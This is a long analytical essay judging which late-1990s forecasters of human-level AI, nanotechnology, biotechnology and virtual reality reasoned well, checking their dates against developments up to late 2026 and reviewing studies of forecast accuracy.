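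- **Parts improve at different rates.** Disks had grown faster than the connections that read them, so the processor sat waiting.
- **Software is brittle.** It "breaks before it bends", and old code written for different purposes causes incompatibilities that someone must fix by hand. The larger the program, the more of these there are.

He also doubted that programs could escape the problem by evolving. Researchers had tried to breed software for more than a decade, with some impressive isolated results but no improvement in software generally. In the systems he knew, the parts that could change quickly could not change very much, just as germs adapt to a new drug within years but would take an extremely long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone employed to keep the computers running.

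Lanier admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Moravec had pointed out two years earlier that speech recognisers learned from examples. He wrote that once computers passed about 100 MIPS, programs had too many adjustable settings for people to tune by hand, and learning worked better. His example was Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon that adjusted itself using hundreds of hours of recordings. Lanier had good evidence that hand-written software was brittle, but much less evidence about software that learned from examples.

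Kurzweil replied on Edge that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which people are so absorbed in today's difficulties that they miss the long-term trend. Biochemists had made that mistake about the human genome, he said, and others had made it about the internet, which had only tens of thousands of connected computers in the mid-1980s but was doubling every year. Both examples are real, but letters of DNA read and computers connected are easy to count, and nobody had a unit for the quality of software. Bostrom acknowledged this problem in a 2000 postscript, which reported that hardware was ahead of schedule and that software progress was "more difficult to quantify".

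### Whether faster means cleverer

Some critics thought no amount of speed would be enough. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by rules and so doesn't understand them. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human insight can't be reduced to computation. At the Carnegie Mellon conference in 2000, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter argued that a thinking computer would need emotions and dreams. According to Scientific American, he said people would first have to work out how to make a computer hallucinate.

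Searle's argument has little bearing on forecasts, because a machine that proved theorems and ran factories without understanding anything would still transform the economy. Penrose's argument would matter more, since it implies that machines could never do some of the things mathematicians do. Moravec thought people should judge minds by their performance. Kasparov sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while its builders, who knew how it worked, saw only a fast search. Moravec predicted that engineers would be the last to admit that machines have minds.

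Lanier argued that when a person can't tell a computer from a human being in this test, the machine may have become smarter, or the person may have lowered their standards. He said Americans already borrowed money they didn't need in order to raise the credit ratings that simple programs gave them. This is a good warning against judging machines by people's impressions, but it doesn't apply to a chess result or a proof, which can be checked.

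Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, made the more practical objection that intelligence requires more than speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and little came of it. Programmers knew how to use speed to play good chess, but not good Go, let alone to reason about everyday matters. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most of his colleagues believed. He said that a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, and that the computers of the previous decades had been a hundred million times too weak. But the comparison with a mouse shows only that a mouse-sized brain is too small. Whales have larger brains than people, so size alone can't be enough.

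### Why most forecasters sided with the critics

Much of the evidence in 2000 was consistent with both sides' views. Moravec estimated that the best AI programs of 1998 had about 1/200,000 of the computing power of a human brain, so he expected them to be stupid. Lanier and Duch expected the same, for different reasons. When a robot got stuck under a potted plant, the cause could have been a lack of computing power or a lack of ideas. People who had to choose relied on the field's past promises, many of which had been wrong, and on their own experience of software that crashed.

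Believers also had to accept a longer chain of assumptions: that chips would keep improving for another 20 or 30 years, that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, and that the software would follow once the hardware existed. The forecast depended on all three. The last was the hardest to defend because no measured trend supported it, and veterans of AI were among those who doubted it. Moravec reported that many of them scoffed at his dates and thought a few centuries more believable.

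Confidence that AI would transform the world was more common in some circles than in others. Lanier wrote that many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming upheaval. Most of his colleagues also assumed that computers could become conscious, and he described his refusal to count computers among the things that deserve empathy as "unpopular and even resented". His circle consisted of technologists close to Silicon Valley and the leading universities. The officials and survey panels who compared several technologies mostly belonged to other circles, and Bainbridge's contributors predicted brain-like machines for 2085.

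Many panels also chose forecast periods too short to include human-level AI. The National Intelligence Council and RAND looked ahead to 2015, and the George Washington University list covered one decade. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected human-level machines well after that. A panel could therefore have left human-level AI out of its report without disagreeing with any number in Moravec's paper.

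## Whether the AI forecasters were right for the right reasons

In 2000 the most famous achievement in AI was a program that could only play chess. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

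Even specialists had expected this to take decades. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this kind, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Their median answer was about 2054. AI had already solved another problem on the list, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

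By April 2026 the best AI models could also do ordinary work tasks that take a skilled person three hours, succeeding 80% of the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The wider economy has changed much less, and Todd sees no large effect yet on national output or employment.

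Whether this counts as human-level AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two claims about AGI made in September. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought so too. Neither gave a test for it. Test scores can also depend on the software used with a model. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a program in unfamiliar environments without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next.

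### Which old dates still stand

| Forecaster | Forecast of human-level AI or beyond | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Before 2001 | Failed |
| Simon (1965) | By 1985 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| Bostrom (1998) | By about 2033, at less than even odds | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999) | About 2029 | Three years left |
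| Moravec (1999) | By 2050 | Open |
| Legg (2009) | Likeliest in the mid-2020s, better than even odds by the late 2020s | Open |

If Huang's claim is right, Kurzweil's predicted date was about three years too late and Moravec's was more than 20 years too late. Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence, which is a higher bar.

Shane Legg's forecast is the most informative of the eight because he spread his probability over many years. He published it on his blog in 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Aigazine describes a curve that starts near zero in the early 2010s, climbs steeply after 2020 and passes 50% in the late 2020s. The likeliest date was in the mid-2020s, but the probability-weighted average was closer to 2028, because AI could arrive decades after the likeliest date but could not arrive before he wrote.

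Legg has hardly moved the date since. He repeated it in later posts, which is probably why IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* dates the prediction to 2011. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and he now defines it as AI that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. The article says he expects full AGI, which could do everything human minds can, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. On 25 November 2026 he gave a higher provisional estimate, a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

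The Riemann proof is the kind of exceptional achievement that Legg reserves for full AGI, but AI produced it before he was sure that minimal AGI had arrived. AI has not gained abilities in the order that a scale of human ability would suggest.

Legg explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. After reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001, he accepted that computing power and the supply of data would both keep growing exponentially. He concluded that learning programs able to use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would work harder to invent them. Legg's argument linked software to hardware through incentives, whereas Moravec had mainly expected software to follow once computers were cheap enough.

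### What the computing argument got right

Today's AI models are neural networks trained with backpropagation, which researchers have known about since the 1980s. Bostrom doubted it would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used two graphics cards, built for video games, to train a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

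An old method that had looked weak on slow machines worked well on fast ones and kept improving, roughly as Moravec's argument suggested. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues measured how much better language models predict text when trained with more computing power. The errors shrank along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude. Companies could then forecast the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it, which no one had been able to do for hand-written programs.

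The hardware forecasts were also good. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005. He expected his upper figure, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024, and the American machine Summit passed it in 2018. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. A graphics card that Nvidia launched at $999 in January 2025 does about 5.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, more than half of his target, though the units differ slightly.

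Moravec was less accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to roughly match the minds of lizards around 2010, mice around 2020 and monkeys around 2030, and to reason like humans only around 2040. He assumed they would follow the order of evolution, in which abstract thought came last. Language models learned from text instead, and became strong at mathematics long before robots could move around a house as well as a mouse does.

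### A speed without a date

Yudkowsky objected in 2008, and at greater length in 2021, that comparisons with the brain cannot supply a date for AI. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at that level of knowledge. The condition can be written as

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C(t) is the computing power available in year t, K(t) is what people know about AI by then, and R is the computing power that AI requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of C but none of K, and his one value of R came from the brain, a design that nobody knew how to copy.

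The supercomputers were a test of this objection. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, engineers had enough raw speed for a human-level machine in 2005, but nobody knew what program to run on it. More than 20 years later, people still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Moravec could fairly answer that he had tied his date to a $1,000 computer because only cheap machines would let many researchers experiment. But in that case the date depended on how many people were looking for the right software and how long they would take.

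Moravec's figure was also the wrong one to use, because it is the speed of a working brain and learning systems need most of their computing power for training. A brain doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would do about 10²³ in 30 years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would equal about 1,000 such lifetimes, and the $999 graphics card would need more than 50,000 years to finish it.

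No individual with a cheap computer could have trained these models. Moravec had doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Moravec was reasoning about a machine that replaced one worker, but a trained model can serve millions of people at the same time, so a company can recover a cost that would make no sense for a single robot.

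### Computing power, algorithms and data

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since complicated the case for computing power. On 4 December he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

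His figures explain the first claim. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, their training used less than five times as much computation. That is too little to account for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Training runs grew about 40 million-fold between the 2012 image network and GPT-4, so computing power contributed much more to progress in that period than it did afterwards.

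Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on a combined index of many tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
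| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o1 and o3 score far higher on the tests. OpenAI had given them much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3, but it had less reinforcement learning and scored lower than both. Someone who extrapolated only from the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, would have ranked these models wrongly.

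Data mattered too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could get the same result with about a forty-fourth of the computing power needed in 2019. The largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than the models people actually use, so the split may be different in those models.

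Their result also answers Hanson's 1998 question to Moravec about how faster computers would help programs gather everyday knowledge. People had written that knowledge down on the internet, and networks with enough computing power could learn from it. None of the four 1990s forecasts based on computing power included an estimate of how much text would be available. If the internet had stayed small, Moravec's machines could have been fast enough but still had too little to learn from.

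Researchers cannot cleanly divide the credit between these causes, because some algorithms only help much on large computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of a network works on each input. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A rich laboratory would count it as an algorithmic discovery, although a researcher with a small computer would have discarded it.

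Good's argument from 1965, that clever machines would speed up the design of cleverer ones, now has some supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

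Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. He uses a model in which software progress depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the computing budget stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also buys four times as much computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to buy more, since its researchers had more ideas to test, and that AI's share of the speed-up then falls below half. The exponents used to calculate these speeds are assumptions, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. Research is slowed both by a shortage of thought, as Good said, and by a shortage of computing power, as Moravec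 said, and a company that removes one shortage soon runs into the other.

### Expecting a hand-made mind

Some people who bet on AI expected a very different kind of machine. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code well enough to rewrite it, then use its improved intelligence to rewrite it again. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes his 2001 forecast that his small group's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

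The group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began by planning a new programming language called Flare. In its 2001 documentation, it promised that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky also wrote a long technical design for a mind, which broke general intelligence down into levels and components. By about 2005 he thought an improved version of the theory would let a few brilliant programmers build one. Little of this was useful to later AI researchers. The essay's examples were chosen to show Yudkowsky at his worst, as its author admits, but the forecast was specific and its last possible year has passed.

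In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought the typical case would be "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would combine some deep new insights with published research and, after some work, build an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought the world economy might plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had developed nanotechnology. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning the mass of knowledge a mind needs.

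Some of Yudkowsky's reasons were half right. He argued that the design of a brain can't be very complicated, because a person's genes fit into less than a gigabyte. The core program of a modern language model is indeed short, and a good programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines. But genes hold only the starting design, and a brain then learns for decades. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained 175 billion numbers that it had learned from text, and no programmer could have written them by hand. Yudkowsky's argument correctly implied that the design could be simple, but it gave no reason to expect that such a design could learn with little computation.

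Yudkowsky also argued from the gap between people and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small improvement in the brain's architecture. But a human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so someone who emphasized computing power could use the same comparison to argue that a larger brain of much the same design can do very different things.

The history of AI since 2008 fits Hanson's side of the debate much better. By Todd's account, Anthropic had yearly revenue of around $65 billion by September 2026, and its models had helped millions of users long before any of them could design its own successor. Anthropic says of fully self-improving AI, "We are not there yet", though it warns that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would begin in a company that spends tens of billions of dollars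 a year on computing, after the public has used earlier versions for years.

Hanson had a better account than Yudkowsky of what drives AI progress, but it did not give him a better date. In 2012 he reported asking AI researchers how far their specialities had advanced towards human ability over 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and he concluded that at that rate human-level AI was two to four centuries away. He had estimated the progress of molecular nanotechnology in the same way. The method assumes a steady pace, but in the year he published, the Toronto network won its contest and the pace of AI research began to change. Yudkowsky expected AI far too early, and Hanson probably expected it far too late.

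### How much was luck

People who picked AI deserve less credit if they had also picked its rivals. Several of them had.

| Forecaster | Other outcomes he could have claimed as a success |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Molecular nanotechnology, virtual reality or much longer lives |
| Vinge | Enhanced human brains, people closely linked to computers, or networks that "wake up" |
| Bostrom | Molecular nanotechnology, which he ranked as the greatest danger |
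| Yudkowsky | Molecular nanotechnology, which he expected by 2010 |
| Moravec | Robots and copied minds, which needed the same computing power |
| Legg | None of the other three technologies |

If a sound method would always pick AI out of the four technologies, and a person guessing at random would pick it a quarter of the time, one correct pick makes the odds that the method was sound four times as high. If the forecaster would have claimed success whichever of three technologies had succeeded, a guesser would seem right three-quarters of the time, and the same result raises the odds by only a third. Kurzweil backed all four, so his choice of technologies is no evidence that his method was sound, and his case has to rest on his dates and details.

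The six names also can't count as six separate successes, since all but Yudkowsky relied on the same curve of falling computer prices. If that curve had flattened around 2010, as Joy once expected, all five would have been wrong. People had also been predicting human-level AI since at least 1965, usually within a few decades. With so many predictions, somebody's date will eventually look good, and readers will remember that person better than Simon or Good.

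Moravec is the hardest of the forecasters to dismiss as lucky, because he made intermediate predictions that could have failed. He predicted the price and speed of future hardware, and the market has come close to both. He also predicted that learning would beat hand-tuning as computers grew faster, at a time when Lanier was saying that software barely improved. Moravec had already seen learning beat hand-tuning in speech recognition, and the same then happened with images, translation and text. His estimate of the brain's speed mattered much less, because he was right mainly about which kind of program would benefit from cheap computing, and he could defend that claim without knowing how fast a brain works.

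## Which kinds of reasoning separated the better bets from the worse

Moravec made a few forecasts that could have been wrong but turned out right. One person's successes are too few, though, to show that his kind of reasoning works in general. Larger collections of old forecasts offer better evidence, and since 2000 several people have marked each forecast in such collections right or wrong and looked for what the better ones had in common.

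### Kurzweil's marks, from 94% to 7%

Kurzweil gave dates, so people could check him, and several did. Their marks differ enormously:

| Who graded | Forecasts graded | Share right or roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | A longer list of 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
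| A software engineer | 59 with various dates | 7% |

According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil graded 108 forecasts from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and called 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct. His admirers usually quote the 86% figure from a longer list of forecasts.

To get a less partial answer, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). In the main group, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Armstrong thought this a respectable result for specific ten-year forecasts, but far below the accuracy Kurzweil claimed for himself.

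The forecasts for 2019 did worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong's follow-up, collected 3,078 ratings, about half of them an outright "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing simulated touch. The two statements they rated most accurate were that society would still have an underclass and that people would still worry about privacy, neither of which takes an exponential curve to predict.

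Much of the gap between the marks comes from how people count forecasts. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is wrong if counted as one forecast, but half right if split in two. Counting also affects the five forecasts that everyone marked wrong. If nobody can simulate touch convincingly, nobody will prefer simulated touch to the real thing, so one mistake about technology is counted several times.

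The lowest score, 7%, comes from a software engineer who in 2022 graded the futurists on a Wikipedia list. He had not chosen the list, so he could not pick people who would prove a point. He graded Kurzweil on the same forecasts that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, and found 4 of 59 correct. He gave no credit for near misses and skipped statements that something "may" happen, since those can't be wrong. He also noted that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that the economy would not collapse.

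Averaging these marks wouldn't give a true score, but none of the independent graders put Kurzweil above 50%. His predictions still did better than blind guesses would have, because most specific statements about life ten or twenty years ahead turn out false.

### One curve for everything

Kurzweil's record is especially useful for judging trend extrapolation, because he applied the same method to nearly every field. The cost of reading DNA fell even faster than he expected. He expected life expectancy to rise by more than a year every year, but it hardly moved in the United States. Chips shrank as fast as he predicted, but the glasses he expected them to make possible by 2009 came 16 years late and did much less than he had predicted.

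Even in computing, his best subject, Kurzweil expected faster progress than occurred. He predicted that $2,000 would buy about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020. Two of the $999 graphics cards that Nvidia launched in January 2025 do about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, roughly 150 times fewer. From his 1997 starting point, the computing power that $2,000 buys has doubled about every 21 months, compared with the 12 months he assumed. Human-level AI may still arrive close to his date of 2029, but if it does, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars on computers rather than because a personal computer matched the brain.

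Years later, a reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software, such as machine translation and speech recognition, had done much better than his forecasts about new hardware and biology. Nobody in 1999 could have plotted a curve for translation quality, so the most successful forecasts were not the ones best supported by graphs.

### Big ideas against deep knowledge

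The software engineer's other scores were also low. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. The business speaker Patrick Dixon scored highest among the futurists whose predictions could be graded, with 10%. Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*, was mostly too vague to grade, but he tended to pick trends that were about to stop, such as the rising speed of travel.

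Most of these people applied one or two large ideas to everything. Kaku's was that quantum physics, computing and biotechnology would speed one another up. He had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, so a lack of expert contacts can't explain his score. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were becoming cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. People had no use for that many at any price, and they were about to replace the ones they had with mobile phones.

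For contrast, the engineer looked at people who had predicted well. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine forecasts about computing in 2004 and got about half of them right. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the mid-1990s that described in detail how important the web browser would become. These people knew their subject well and reviewed their own mistakes. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets by waiting for other people to say something rash and betting against it. This method is good for winning bets, but it would never lead anyone to predict a large change early.

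The engineer admitted that he chose the good predictors from memory, after they had turned out to be good, which weakens his comparison. But his conclusion agrees with research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of dated forecasts from political experts and found that those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many kinds of evidence. Access to the right information was not enough to predict well. In 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

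Someone who applied this lesson to the four technologies in 2000 would have done badly. Lanier and many AI veterans knew computers well and doubted that machines would soon think, but Kurzweil, who had one big idea, was closer to the truth. Drexler knew more about molecular machines than almost anyone, yet the dates he predicted were wrong. Deep knowledge helped people forecast the next few years of an established business, as Yegge and Microsoft did, but it helped much less with a change that would make the specialists' own methods obsolete. Writing programs by hand was hard in the way Lanier described, and AI succeeded when researchers largely stopped trying to write intelligence by hand.

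Moravec is the best example of someone who combined practical knowledge of a problem with a measured trend. He knew from his own robots how much computing a vision program needs, and he had a curve showing how fast computing was getting cheaper.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

Older forecasts are useful because the deadlines for all their predictions have passed. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which made Kahn the leading professional futurist of the time. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

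Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in different scientific fields to grade each forecast on the list from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the grader wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% met this standard. The best forecasts included cheap long-distance communication, widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to the home, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining.

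A score of 45% over 33 years could be good or bad, depending on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers that they may have meant something weaker, but points to their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated at odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so if the first hundred were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. However, nobody in 1967 had asked other experts to rate the same hundred, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener chose better than their contemporaries would have.

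Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend anyone could see. Falling costs also made experiments cheaper, which let more people contribute improvements that lowered costs further.

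In another data set, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*). They could not explain the difference from their data.

Albright's explanation does not account for every computing forecast, though. Herbert Simon and I. J. Good could see the same falling costs in 1965, when Simon predicted that machines would do any human work by 1985, but both men's forecasts failed. The successful items on the 1967 list describe things that engineers already knew how to make and that only needed to become cheap. Businesses were already buying computers in 1967, but nobody knew how to make a thinking machine, and Simon could not work out from falling prices how long it would take to find out.

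### Curves against panels

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two significantly affected its accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This matches the distinction between choosing a technology and predicting when it will arrive, though an expert who names many plausible developments will also be right about many of them, given enough time.

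Open Philanthropy then paid for a similar study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) managed to check 435 of the forecasts on technology, population, energy and the economy in 16 well-known documents. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way.

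| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without measurements | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Measured trends did best in the table, but the effect of each method is hard to separate from that of the documents that used it. Half of the successes from measured trends came from a single NASA report on space, which got 19 of 28 right. Without it the rate falls to 19 of 52, or 37%, about the same as for mathematical models. Nearly all the expert-panel forecasts came from one RAND exercise of 1964, and that panel may simply have been a poor one. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, which looks back at the exercise, reports that its experts expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, but there were already 7.8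 billion people in 2020. One panellist expected armies to lift enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015*, one of the 16 documents, contained only one long-range forecast that Mullins could check, and it failed. The report's other statements were too vague or too hard to verify.

Mullins's 30% rule, which lets a forecast miss its date by up to 30% of the time it looked ahead, is a fair way to judge the forecasts of the 1990s. Kurzweil's 30-year forecast of human-level AI would count as a success if it came true between 2020 and 2038. Drexler's 1992 estimate that an assembler was 15 years away would have counted if one had appeared by 2011, as would Kurzweil's 2000 forecast of glasses nine years ahead if they had appeared by late 2011. Both of these forecasts failed even with that leeway.

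Mullins found that forecasts succeeded at about the same rate whether they looked ahead 10 years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) or more than 20 years (36%). Much shorter forecasts do seem easier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts of AI test scores with the actual scores at the end of the year. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of computer hacking, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasters were predicting a measured quantity with a recent trend, and there was only about a year in which surprises could happen.

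Muehlhauser, who commissioned the long-range study, thought he had learned little from it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, his account of the project, lists the obstacles. Old forecasts are vague, seldom come with probabilities, and have no simple alternative to compare them with. Forecasters who stick to easy questions will look more accurate than those who try hard ones. Even a clear difference in accuracy between methods may have another cause, since forecasters weren't assigned methods at random.

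Armstrong argued that formal models generally beat experts, but that choosing a model for a technology that has never existed is itself an expert's guess. Forecasters who rely on trend curves face the same problem, because they have to choose which curve matters. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five famous claims about AI, including Kurzweil's, and called for more uncertainty in all of them.

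### Eight questions about the four technologies

The table below lists questions that a forecaster could have asked in 2000, suggested mostly by the graded studies and partly by arguments made at the time. The answers describe the situation in 2000, except in the second row, where the answer became clear only later.

| Question | Molecular nanotechnology | Biotechnology | Virtual reality | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
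| Was there a measured trend? | Yes, in miniaturisation | Yes, in DNA sequencing | Yes, in chips and displays | Yes, in computing per dollar |
| Was the measured quantity the bottleneck? | No | Rarely | No | Largely |
| Did each step earn money? | No | Yes | A little | Yes, mostly from other uses of chips |
| Were trials fast and cheap? | No | In the laboratory, but not in patients | For programs, but not for headsets | Yes |
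| Had buyers shown demand? | Nothing to buy | Yes | In niches | For narrow tools |
| Was there a natural proof of possibility? | Yes, the ribosome | Yes, living cells | Yes, dreams | Yes, the brain |
| Did it have momentum? | Yes, under a broader name | Yes | No | No |
| Did most specialists back the large claims? | No | Yes | Some | No |
| **Position in 2026** | Not built | Large effects, slowly | Niche | Largest effects |

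Asking whether nature shows that a technology is possible doesn't help in choosing among the four, because the answer is always yes. Drexler argued from the ribosome that molecular machines were possible, and Moravec argued from the brain that intelligent machines were. Both arguments were sound, but they didn't show that people could soon find a way to build such machines. Drexler's example was arguably better understood, since biologists in 2000 knew much more about how a ribosome works than about how a brain does.

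The existence of a trend fails in the same way. Every technology that interests futurists has some number that is improving quickly, and an enthusiast will find it. So the useful question is whether the improving number is the one that holds everything else back. Computer engineers have a formula for a similar problem, known as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

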